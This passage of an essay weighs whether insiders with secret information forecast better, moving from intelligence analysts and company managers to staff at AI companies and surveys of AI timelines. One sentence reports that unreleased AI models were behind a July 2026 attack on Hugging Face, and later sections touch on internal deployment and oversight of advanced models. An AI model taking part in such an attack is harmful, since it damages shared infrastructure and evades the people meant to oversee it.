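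The questions may also have been poorly suited to measuring the value of secrets, because they had to be ones on which members of the public could make a sensible forecast. In Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'*, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment concedes that his forecasters add little when there isn't much public information, as when leaders base a decision on classified data.

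The analysts normally write reports rather than trade in a market, and reports are hard to score because they use words like "likely" or "may" instead of probabilities like 70%. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 41 reports on more than 30 regions and had readers translate the wording into probabilities. The classified market's forecasts were more accurate than those in the reports.

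Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, objected that a report's measured accuracy might depend on who translated it into probabilities. The readers' average Brier scores for these translations ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 and correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with the accuracy of the same readers' own forecasts.

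Analysts do well in a much larger sample. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) examined 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports. About 2,000 of them used words that could be converted to numbers, and these were very well calibrated, though a little too cautious. Nobody has measured how well the same analysts would have done without the secret information.

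### Why secret information seems better

People give information more weight just because it is secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested this in three experiments on judgments about US foreign policy.

In the first, Travers and colleagues asked 97 Americans to imagine advising the State Department on whether to support four foreign politicians. Each politician came with one favourable and one unfavourable piece of information. Some participants read that the unfavourable piece was classified and the favourable one was public, and others read the opposite. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 2.53 when the unfavourable piece was classified and 3.01 when the favourable piece was.

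In the second experiment, 56 students read two real policy papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council. Each student saw a stamp on only one of the papers, showing that it had once been secret. Students rated the Council's paper 8 out of 11 on average with the stamp and 6.89 without it. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) gives a smaller gap for the same experiment, 7.46 against 6.93. If those figures are averages over both papers, the stamp had almost no effect on the State Department paper's rating.

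The third experiment used the Council's paper again, and participants showed the same preference. They also judged other people's decisions more favorably when those decisions were based on secret information.

These are modest effects in small samples. The participants were students and people recruited online, who had only the text and the label to judge by. Someone who reads classified reports every day might be either more or less sceptical of them.

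It is also unclear whether the participants made a mistake. A comment on Richey's article is signed Dick Heuer, the name of a retired CIA officer who wrote a standard book on analysts' biases. The commenter says nobody should call the preference a bias without evidence that a classified report is less likely to be accurate than a newspaper report of the same event. A commenter on Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (2013) adds that the writer of a secret document can use every public source and some others as well.

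Travers and colleagues assigned the secrecy labels at random, so the labels were unrelated to quality, but the participants could not have known this. If secret documents are somewhat better on average, readers are right to trust them somewhat more. How much more depends on what officials classify, and the label is weaker evidence when they classify nearly everything. The experiments therefore show that people trust information more when it is labeled secret. Judging whether they trust it too much requires cases in which the truth came out later.

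### Iraq and Ukraine

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Their investigators searched the country for more than a year and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about these weapons.

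The claim about mobile biological laboratories came mainly from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence was handling him, and American analysts could not question him. His story reached them in about a hundred separate reports. Most of these repeated what one man had said, like Goldman's disciples repeating a single guru, so the hundredth should have added nothing to the first. But anyone who saw only the reports would easily have mistaken them for independent confirmation.

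The nuclear claim relied heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to artillery rockets, and they were right. Both agencies had clearances and had studied the same tubes, so the specialists' advantage came from their engineering knowledge rather than their access.

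The public could not see most of this argument. The agencies published a version of the estimate that left out many of its qualifications and the names of the agencies that disagreed. A citizen who trusted the insiders was therefore relying on a weaker consensus than the published version suggested. The same could happen with any organisation that releases a conclusion without its staff's objections.

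Secrecy also delayed the correction of mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy and Error Correction in Open Source Intel* observes that when agencies restrict who can read their work, they lose chances to have errors found. For example, the US government held documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. When it finally passed them to the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspectors soon recognised them as forgeries, partly by checking names and dates against public sources.

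Many outsiders, including foreign governments and independent experts, also believed that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons. The political scientist Robert Jervis later argued that better analysis would have made the agencies much less certain, but probably would not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

Iraq is also only one case, so it can't show how often secret evidence misleads. Friedman and Zeckhauser note in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the US intelligence community does not systematically score its estimates, so critics generalise from a few famous cases. People remember Iraq, like Rutherford's speech, because it was a conspicuous mistake.

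The invasion of Ukraine is a contrasting case. From early December 2021, US intelligence described the risk of a Russian attack as notable, and later as very high. According to the Institute for Progress, users of the public forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion above 50% only in mid-February. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, they gave Russian troops only a 15% chance of entering Kyiv.

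Secret intelligence was useful for predicting Russia's invasion of Ukraine because the invasion depended on the Russian government's plans, and that government was lying about them. Intelligence was less useful for predicting how the war would go. American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, but it held. The outcome depended on how hard Ukrainians would fight and how well the Russian army would perform, and neither could be learned from stolen plans.

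### Ellsberg's warning

In his 2002 memoir *Secrets*, Daniel Ellsberg describes a conversation he had in late 1968 with Henry Kissinger, who was about to become national security adviser. Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had worked in the Pentagon, told Kissinger that he would soon receive a dozen or more special clearances and described how they would affect him.

First he would be thrilled. Then he would feel like a fool for having written about these subjects for years without knowing that such information existed. After a few weeks he would be used to it and think everyone who didn't have it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to notice how much the secret material left out and how often it was wrong. By then he would find it very hard to learn from anyone without the clearances. While they talked he would wonder, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?"

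Elga recommends almost exactly that question to a listener with extra information. But the city official can tell the engineer about the clerks' contract and hear his answer, whereas Kissinger was not allowed to tell a visitor what he knew and would have had to imagine the visitor's answer. Someone in that position may be tempted to assume that the visitor would come to agree with him. Ellsberg thought that people with clearances eventually stop listening and think only about what impression they want the visitor to leave with.

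Ellsberg's warning affects how much weight an insider's judgment deserves. In the previous section, the engineer deserved all the weight only if he had already taken into account everything the crowd knew. If Ellsberg is right, people with secrets slowly stop taking in what the crowd knows, so their overall judgment may not improve even as their private information does.

This is one man's memory of a private conversation more than thirty years earlier, so it is weak evidence on its own. A 2023 paper from National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, supports part of his account. According to the paper, the agencies strongly prefer classified information to open sources, at times "to the detriment of accuracy".

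Organisations also ignore good forecasts for reasons other than secrecy. The analysts' prediction market was itself classified, but their colleagues hardly used it. One official estimated that between 10 and 20 finished reports had cited it before the market's funding ran out in 2020. Samotin and colleagues asked 25 officials who knew about the market and the tournament why this happened. Sixty percent blamed the way agencies work, including the lack of career rewards for using the forecasts. One said the method threatened the hierarchy because it counted everyone's opinion equally, whatever their rank. Another had assumed that the people using it were bored and "did not have an actual job".

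### Managers against outside analysts

Company earnings allow a cleaner test of inside information, because many firms publish forecasts and report results on schedule. A company's managers know about its orders, costs and plans long before anyone else, while the analysts who follow it for investors mostly rely on what it publishes.

Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012), in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, compared managers' and analysts' forecasts of annual earnings per share. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on decisions they made that outsiders could not easily foresee, such as how to handle an unusually large stock of unsold goods. Analysts were more accurate when a company's fortunes moved with wider economic factors, such as national output or the price of energy.

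An airline's managers know which routes they will cut next spring, and analysts can only guess. But if next year's profit depends mostly on the price of oil, that knowledge does not help much. An analyst who covers several airlines and has spent years studying how fuel prices affect them may well predict the profit better.

Managers could have read the analysts' work, and by combining public forecasts of the economy with private knowledge of the firm, they should have beaten the analysts on both kinds of question. The results suggest that managers don't combine the two properly, and they may give too much weight to what they see every day.

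The later *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) complicates this. It reports that managers become more accurate relative to analysts during downturns, when the wider economy would seem to matter most. Investors also respond more to managers' forecasts in these periods. If investors had overreacted to bad news, share prices would have bounced back in the following weeks, but they did not.

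The two findings can be reconciled because the difficult question changes. Before a recession, it is whether one is coming, and managers have no special knowledge of that. Once everybody knows the recession has arrived, managers who have seen the order book can judge how it will affect their own company better than anyone outside.

The engineer in the previous section is in a similar position, since he knows much more about his company's next model than about the city's budgets and unions. But if the government suddenly restricted computer chip sales, he might be the best person to ask how long the restriction would delay his company's work.

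Managers also have the advantage of partly controlling the results they forecast. A manager who forecasts a small profit can delay some spending to make sure of it, and the head of an AI company who predicts a release in June can order one. Such forecasts are partly statements of intention, so they can be very reliable about what the company will do without showing any skill at predicting how the world will respond.

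### What expertise adds without secrets

Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from political experts in the 1980s, long before the Good Judgment Project, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. The study covered almost 300 experts and over 28,000 predictions, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*. A typical question offered three possible futures, such as a country's economy growing faster, more slowly or at the same rate as before.

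On average, the experts did only a little better than someone who gave each possible outcome the same chance. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, were more accurate than the experts.

Knowledge did improve forecasts in Tetlock's study, but most of the benefit came from being well informed about world affairs. A further ten years spent studying one country added little. Many people concluded from the study that experts are no better than amateurs, because specialists were hardly more accurate than "dilettantes". But Arb found that the dilettantes were also experts with doctorates, answering questions outside their own area. Undergraduates did far worse than either group.

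How the experts thought made more difference to their accuracy. Tetlock found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range predictions about their own subjects, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their theory. This is a reason for caution about forecasts from AI researchers who have spent their careers on one idea of how machines will become intelligent, whether they expect success in five years or never.

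Over longer periods, the value of expertise seems to depend on the subject. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. This is probably because a country needs years to build a bomb and has to take steps that a specialist can recognise, while borders often move because a government collapses, which can happen quickly. An advanced technology may be more like the bomb, since someone has to build the laboratories and factories first. One difference is that everyone in 1988 already knew a nuclear bomb was possible, so the forecasters only had to predict who would get one.

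Outsiders also have difficulty telling which experts are good. In *Predicting experimental results*, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked academics to predict how different incentives would affect people's effort at a simple task. As a group, the experts came closer to the results than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives. Professors did no better than junior researchers, and highly cited academics did no better than those with few citations. The average of all the experts' forecasts beat 96% of the individual ones. DellaVigna and Pope also used signs such as effort and earlier accuracy to identify some non-experts who then did better than the experts on new predictions.

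That weakens the case for using credentials, one of Goldman's five sources of evidence, to choose between two experts, though credentials may still help to separate experts from everyone else.

Arb tried to bring such comparisons together in a review. Most usefully, it split the question "do forecasters beat experts?" into several and answered each separately.

| Claim | Arb's verdict | Arb's confidence |
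| --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled forecasters beat the general public | Yes | 99% |
| Skilled forecasters beat simple statistical models | Yes | 95% |
| Superforecasters beat analysts with classified data by 30% | A misconception; the two markets were about equal | 85% |
| A crowd of forecasters beats a crowd of experts | By about 3%, in one unpublished study | Not stated |
| Expertise could add a lot in complex fields such as machine learning | Plausible | 40% |

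The confidence figures are the reviewers' own opinions. The reviewers spent about two weeks on the work, and complain that few studies compare forecasters with experts and that most of those that do are poor.

The 3% in the table comes from 217 questions about infectious diseases. The most accurate people in that study were experts who also had practice at forecasting. But all the experts had volunteered, so they may have been better at forecasting than most of their colleagues.

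The line on machine learning matters most for AI and is among the least certain. Arb argues that nobody can predict what larger models will do without understanding how they work. The Institute for Progress article goes further on research mathematics, arguing that a generalist would probably not understand the question. Tournaments in which experts and generalists both forecast AI can test these claims directly, and the section on track records describes them.

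### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experts are better in some fields than in others, and two psychologists who disagreed about expertise worked out a joint explanation. Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses and admired how quickly they reached good decisions. Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgment and distrusted experts' hunches. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an intuition is trustworthy when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that the signs a person notices predict what happens, and the person must have had long practice, with prompt, clear feedback, to learn which signs to look for.

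Some nurses who care for premature babies can tell that a baby has an infection before the blood test shows it. They can learn to do this because infected babies look and behave differently, and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. People who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts usually have no such reliable signs to learn from, so practice doesn't help them much.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions came true because he was infecting them.

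Technology forecasting has a milder version of this problem. For decades, chipmakers expected the number of components on a chip to double about every two years. The forecast was accurate partly because they planned their investments to meet that schedule. A forecaster in that industry could have had an excellent record and still been bad at predicting technologies that companies weren't already spending billions to deliver.

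An engineer who trains AI models nearly meets both conditions for one kind of forecast. Some measures of a model's performance improve smoothly as developers use more computing power, and the engineer learns within months whether a guess about the next model was right. But this regularity may not last, since a method that has worked for years can stop working.

He meets neither condition when he forecasts the transformation of office work, because that change is slow and has no close precedent. Historians and economists can also draw on earlier changes, such as the spread of electricity and the telephone, but that gives them only a few dozen loosely similar cases, far fewer than the thousands of babies the nurse can learn from.

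Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, so a forecaster who doesn't meet them may still have a good argument. Someone who predicts the price of solar panels from forty years of prices doesn't need a trained instinct, but he should be able to show the prices and explain why the trend should continue, so that other people can check his argument. If an insider says he can't show his evidence but has a strong feeling about where things are going, a listener has little besides the two conditions to judge him by.

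Kahneman and Klein agreed that confidence is a poor guide to whether someone's intuition is right, because people can feel just as sure in a field where nobody can learn to predict anything. An engineer who has been right about six models in a row may feel equally certain when he makes predictions about the city's clerks.

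## What people inside AI companies know before everyone else

The engineer whose five-year forecast reached the city official works with things nobody outside his company has seen. Some will be public within months, and others may never be. Only a few have much to do with the future of her clerks.

### The kinds of secret

Someone who works at an AI company can try new models before the public can. If a new model already handles planning applications well, he can be fairly sure that a planning official's software supplier will offer something similar soon. This advantage usually lasts for months, and it helps most with forecasts over a similar period and little with predicting what the official's office will be like in 2045.

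Training methods can stay private for longer. In 2022 Google DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between making a model larger and training it on more text. People at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them, according to *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 essay by Buck and Anders from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. A rough guide to how long such an advantage lasts is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. But a developer can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, without learning how its makers trained it, so the methods may stay secret after the abilities have spread. A new method matters for forecasts several years ahead because it can change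 how fast all later models improve.

The research results that insiders see first include failures. Buck and Anders think that OpenAI's staff learned well before others that giving models more trial-and-error training on long tasks would not be enough to produce enormous gains. Companies like to announce successes but have little reason to announce failures, so failures may stay private longest. They are also among the few secrets that matter for forecasts of a decade or more, because they can rule out an approach that outsiders still think is promising.

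Spending plans matter for forecasts of two or three years, because a data centre ordered today limits what a company can train once the building opens. These plans are hard to hide for long, since the company needs land, chips and a great deal of electricity, and must report its spending if its shares trade publicly. Schedules are easier to keep quiet. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The company announced the delay on 30 November, so outsiders learned of it only in the month when the work was due to begin.

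Employees also know how their organisation behaves, including who listens to bad news and what managers do when a safety test goes badly. Buck and Anders point out that this isn't really secret, but outsiders find it very hard to judge. There is also no set date when it becomes public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described the internal debates, and several employees said they felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This knowledge helps to predict what a company will do with a dangerous system, whether this year or in twenty years, but not when the system will exist.

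### Two and a half months of foresight

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and wrote the first draft of the essay, tried to put a number on the value of this inside knowledge. His median guess is that a job at a frontier company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with the private information that comes with it, would be as useful to him as a crystal ball showing everything he will know 2.5 months from now. Company staff he has asked tend to give similar answers, though he would like to see a proper survey.

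He reaches the number by going through what employees learn. He thinks their most important advantage is in safety work, where they learn how companies train models to behave well, what goes wrong, and how the companies fix it. For example, outsiders know very little about "character training", which shapes a model's personality. He ranks advance knowledge of capabilities second and technical secrets last. In his view, none of the publicly known changes to model architecture since GPT-1 in 2018 matter much for understanding whether AI systems will have the wrong goals.

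AI companies hide some projects from most of their own staff, and employees hear news from rival companies about as late as anyone else. Shlegeris guesses that being a technical employee closes a bit more than half of the knowledge gap between an outside researcher like himself and the company's chief executive.

The official should be careful with this number. It measures how useful the information is for making AI go well, and someone who only wants to predict dates would probably care less about character training and more about failed experiments. It is also Shlegeris's guess about his own position. He talks to company researchers all the time and hears a lot of gossip, so the same job would teach the official far more than it would teach him. But he already knows much of what she lacks, so she could learn that from a well-connected outsider.

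Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys about a year apart. At that rate, it would move just under three years in 2.5 months. This is probably an overestimate, because ChatGPT came out between the surveys. The official is choosing between five years and twenty, so a three-year shift would help but wouldn't settle her question, and she could learn most of it by waiting until spring. But for a bank that must fix its software before criminals get the next model, 2.5 months may be most of the time it has.

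Even insiders who know their own company's models well can be surprised by how the public reacts to them or by what a competitor has built. The reception of ChatGPT in late 2022 seems to have surprised even the people who had worked on it. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model released two years later, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies.

### From GPT-4 to the Riemann hypothesis

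Since that estimate, unreleased models have done things that no outsider could have seen by testing the public ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's best public model on 9 November 2026. In the same month, as Mills reports, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years, using a research version of Claude that the company had not released. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped to produce hundreds of other proofs. (A later section covers how mathematicians check such results.)

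A few months earlier, outsiders had little evidence of what Anthropic's internal models could do. When an internal OpenAI model solved three more of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #162* that Anthropic had chosen not to show what its unreleased models could do in mathematics, and that the company tended to be relatively weak in the subject. His reading of the public evidence was reasonable, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting what happened in November.

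The table lists some cases with known dates. It separates when the public learned what a model could do from when people could use it, because outsiders can update their forecasts on that information before they can use the model.

| Model | Insiders had it | Public learned what it could do | Public could use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of pretraining | March 2023 | March 2023 |
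| OpenAI's o1 | Early version by November 2023 | September 2024 | September 2024 |
| OpenAI's mathematics Olympiad model | By July 2025 | July 2025 | Not by late August 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About March 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026, through a successor |
| Claude research version | By November 2026 | November 2026 | Not by late November 2026 |

Buck and Anders put the gap between insiders and the public at about seven months for GPT-4 and ten for o1, the first OpenAI model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI was so secretive about this method that, according to one account they heard, it wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about it. Another model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's leading school mathematics competition, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reported that the public would have to wait months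 for it. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview about a month after its staff began using it. On 9 June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model of the same class that was safe enough for general use.

In these cases, outsiders now hear about new capabilities sooner than they did in 2023, but how long they wait to use a model shows no clear trend. However, the delays are measured from different starting points (the end of pretraining is earlier than the first internal use), and the table can only include models that were eventually revealed. Sometimes a model is revealed because of an incident it was involved in. Unreleased models were behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and people who had never heard of those models learned about their capabilities from the investigation.

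Months may also be the wrong unit for measuring how far ahead insiders are. If AI systems start improving twice as fast, a company that still holds its models back for three months is withholding as much progress as it used to make in six.

### An outside look at the private data

This seems to have happened at Anthropic in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks there between August and October to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

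A forecaster with only the public models could easily have missed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a single jump and progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out. So the capability gap between internal and public models has probably grown at Anthropic, even if the gap in months has not. Insiders can also get more out of a model that everyone has. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says companies run their AIs with something like 10,000 times more computing power than outsiders do.

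The result surprised people who follow AI closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris's at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz thinks they should have. People with inside information had been saying in public that AI was moving fast, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. METR published in early November, so anyone who believed him was about two months ahead of the outside confirmation, close to the lead that Shlegeris's crystal ball would have given them.

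METR's number is uncertain, so this may not be a clear win for the insiders. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Greenblatt's forecast is inside that range. But METR had stronger reasons for its conclusion than it could publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, and said it aimed to protect information that could help other AI developers.

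Anthropic's staff also knew slightly more than they told the public. In August the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just under two. There the company added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two, though it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. By METR's calculation, one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

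### If one company pulls ahead

In May, Buck and Anders expected employees' advantage to shrink for a while, because competition forces companies to release models quickly. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months when nobody else had anything like it, but it probably couldn't do that now. By the same reasoning, the advantage would grow again if one company got far ahead, for example because its AI systems were speeding up its research, since it would have less to lose by delaying releases.

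The company would also have reasons to delay a public release. One, raised in AI Frontiers, is that selling a tool that speeds up AI research would help its competitors. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, adds that a release takes effort away from building the next model. Staff have to build safeguards against misuse, deal with lawyers and cloud providers, and train the model to make slides and videos, which the company's own researchers don't need it to do. The company may also fear how voters and governments will react if each release threatens another group of jobs. Patel expects the leading company to care more about reaching superintelligence first than about sales of its current models.

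Fear of the models themselves could have the same effect. Mills describes a debate among employees about whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally. Patel objects that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous when it is helping to build its successor. He proposes barring companies from using a model for that purpose until the public has had it for at least 90 days. This would limit how far the models that do AI research could get ahead of those available to the public.

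Other measures share the information with fewer people. Buck and Anders mention a California law that requires companies to report to the state's emergency services office every three months on the risks from models they use internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators may soon know nearly as much as the engineer does, but the official will learn only what they are allowed to publish.

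### A few hundred people

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had left OpenAI that spring, made the best-known claim that insiders could see what was coming. He wrote in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was about to happen, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

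Most of Aschenbrenner's argument used public trends rather than secrets. He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2 times, and that better algorithms were adding about as much again, for a combined factor of ten each year. He added the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use tools and work for longer, and compared the total with the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He wrote that everything in the series came from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or San Francisco gossip.

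If so, a reader in 2024 didn't need to defer to the few hundred. She could check the growth rates herself and then ask whether another several-thousandfold increase would produce an AI researcher, a question nobody could settle with secret data. The group would differ from others in taking the trend seriously, so in Hall's terms Aschenbrenner was describing analyst-experts.

Secret information may still have made insiders more confident that the trend would continue. Aschenbrenner predicted large gains from letting models think about a problem for much longer. OpenAI had been working on this since at least the previous November and released o1 three months after he published. Public papers pointed the same way, but someone who had seen an early version working would have had much better grounds for the prediction. Outsiders can't tell whether he was relying on the papers or on inside knowledge,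 so it is hard to know how much extra weight they should have given his prediction because of his former job.

### The same data, different conclusions

Sarma and colleagues found that people in the same organisation with the same data often reach very different AGI timelines. Insiders disagree almost as much about what is happening now. When Anthropic asked 16 of its staff how much Claude Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity, the answers ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that spread is real, since people do different jobs. But there was a similar dispute about the company as a whole after Mythos arrived. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that well-informed employees who had thought about the question in some detail put the speed-up of their work closer to 1.5 times than 4.

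METR and Anthropic also disagreed after looking at the same private figures. In August, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached its early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

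Some of the employees who spoke to Mills believed that researchers would find a way to control the most advanced models, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones. Buck and Anders know company employees who moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI after seeing how models are trained, and others who say the private information made little difference.

Part of the explanation is that the private data doesn't settle the questions people disagree about. Sarma and colleagues group the disputes over AGI into three: the limits of current methods, how fast capabilities will grow, and how fast society will change as a result. An insider's data is almost no help in predicting how fast society will change. It provides some evidence about the limits of current methods, though a model that is better than the last one doesn't show where the improvement will stop. Insiders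 have more private evidence about how fast capabilities are growing than about the other two questions, but even there METR reports that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to interpret it as a whole.

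## How each group's technology forecasts have turned out

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions that named a date, and found that more than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years from the time of writing. They also found that expert and non-expert predictions were indistinguishable from each other and from older predictions that had already failed.

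This doesn't show which of the remaining predictions will come true, but a forecast that is always "about 20 years" away is no more informative than the enthusiastic engineer's "soon". Sarma and colleagues leave open whether recent surveys of AI researchers show the same habit. In 2016, the median researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2061, 45 years away. In the 2023 survey, the median was 2047, 24 years away. The researchers had clearly updated, since a constant 45-year gap would have given 2068, but their new forecast fell within the old window of 15 to 25 years.

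### Two surveys of AI researchers

It is too early to check forecasts for 2047, but some of the smaller milestones that researchers gave dates for have been reached. In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their answers with what had happened several years later and counted six milestones they had expected too early and six too late. Their median date for a good high-school history essay was 2023, which was exactly right.

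Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and mostly different researchers. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of it happening so early. They also gave future dates for milestones that AI had already reached. For example, they didn't expect an AI to play poker as well as a champion until 2027, but one had beaten champions in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey, and Alexander's judges ruled that it reached five more milestones, which the researchers had placed between four and ten years away.

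Alexander suspects that people answer such questions by picking a number of years that sounds reasonable. In both surveys, the researchers put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, middling ones five to ten years away and hard ones about fifty. In 2016 the middling tasks were about that far off, so those forecasts looked like foresight. By 2022 AI could already do some of them. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if the researchers had given the same number of years both times. Anyone who judged the researchers only by how the first survey's forecasts turned out would have trusted the second survey far too much.

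The researchers were also poor at predicting which milestones would come first. The correlation between the tasks they expected soonest and the ones AI mastered was only 0.1 to 0.2. In 2022 the task they expected soonest was beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, which no AI had done when Alexander wrote.

### The 2022 tournament

Surveys of researchers can't show whether other groups would have forecast better. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute put the same questions to superforecasters and to experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments.

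By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that later occurred. Three of the results are scores on benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
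| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups did badly, though the superforecasters did worse. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the other group's 8.6% gets 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. An uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

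The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. A listener who had trusted both groups equally on AI should now favour the experts by roughly three or four to one. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would treat the results as independent, when all four came about because language models improved much faster than people in 2022 expected.

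Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts had expected 0.60 million, about sixty times the actual amount.

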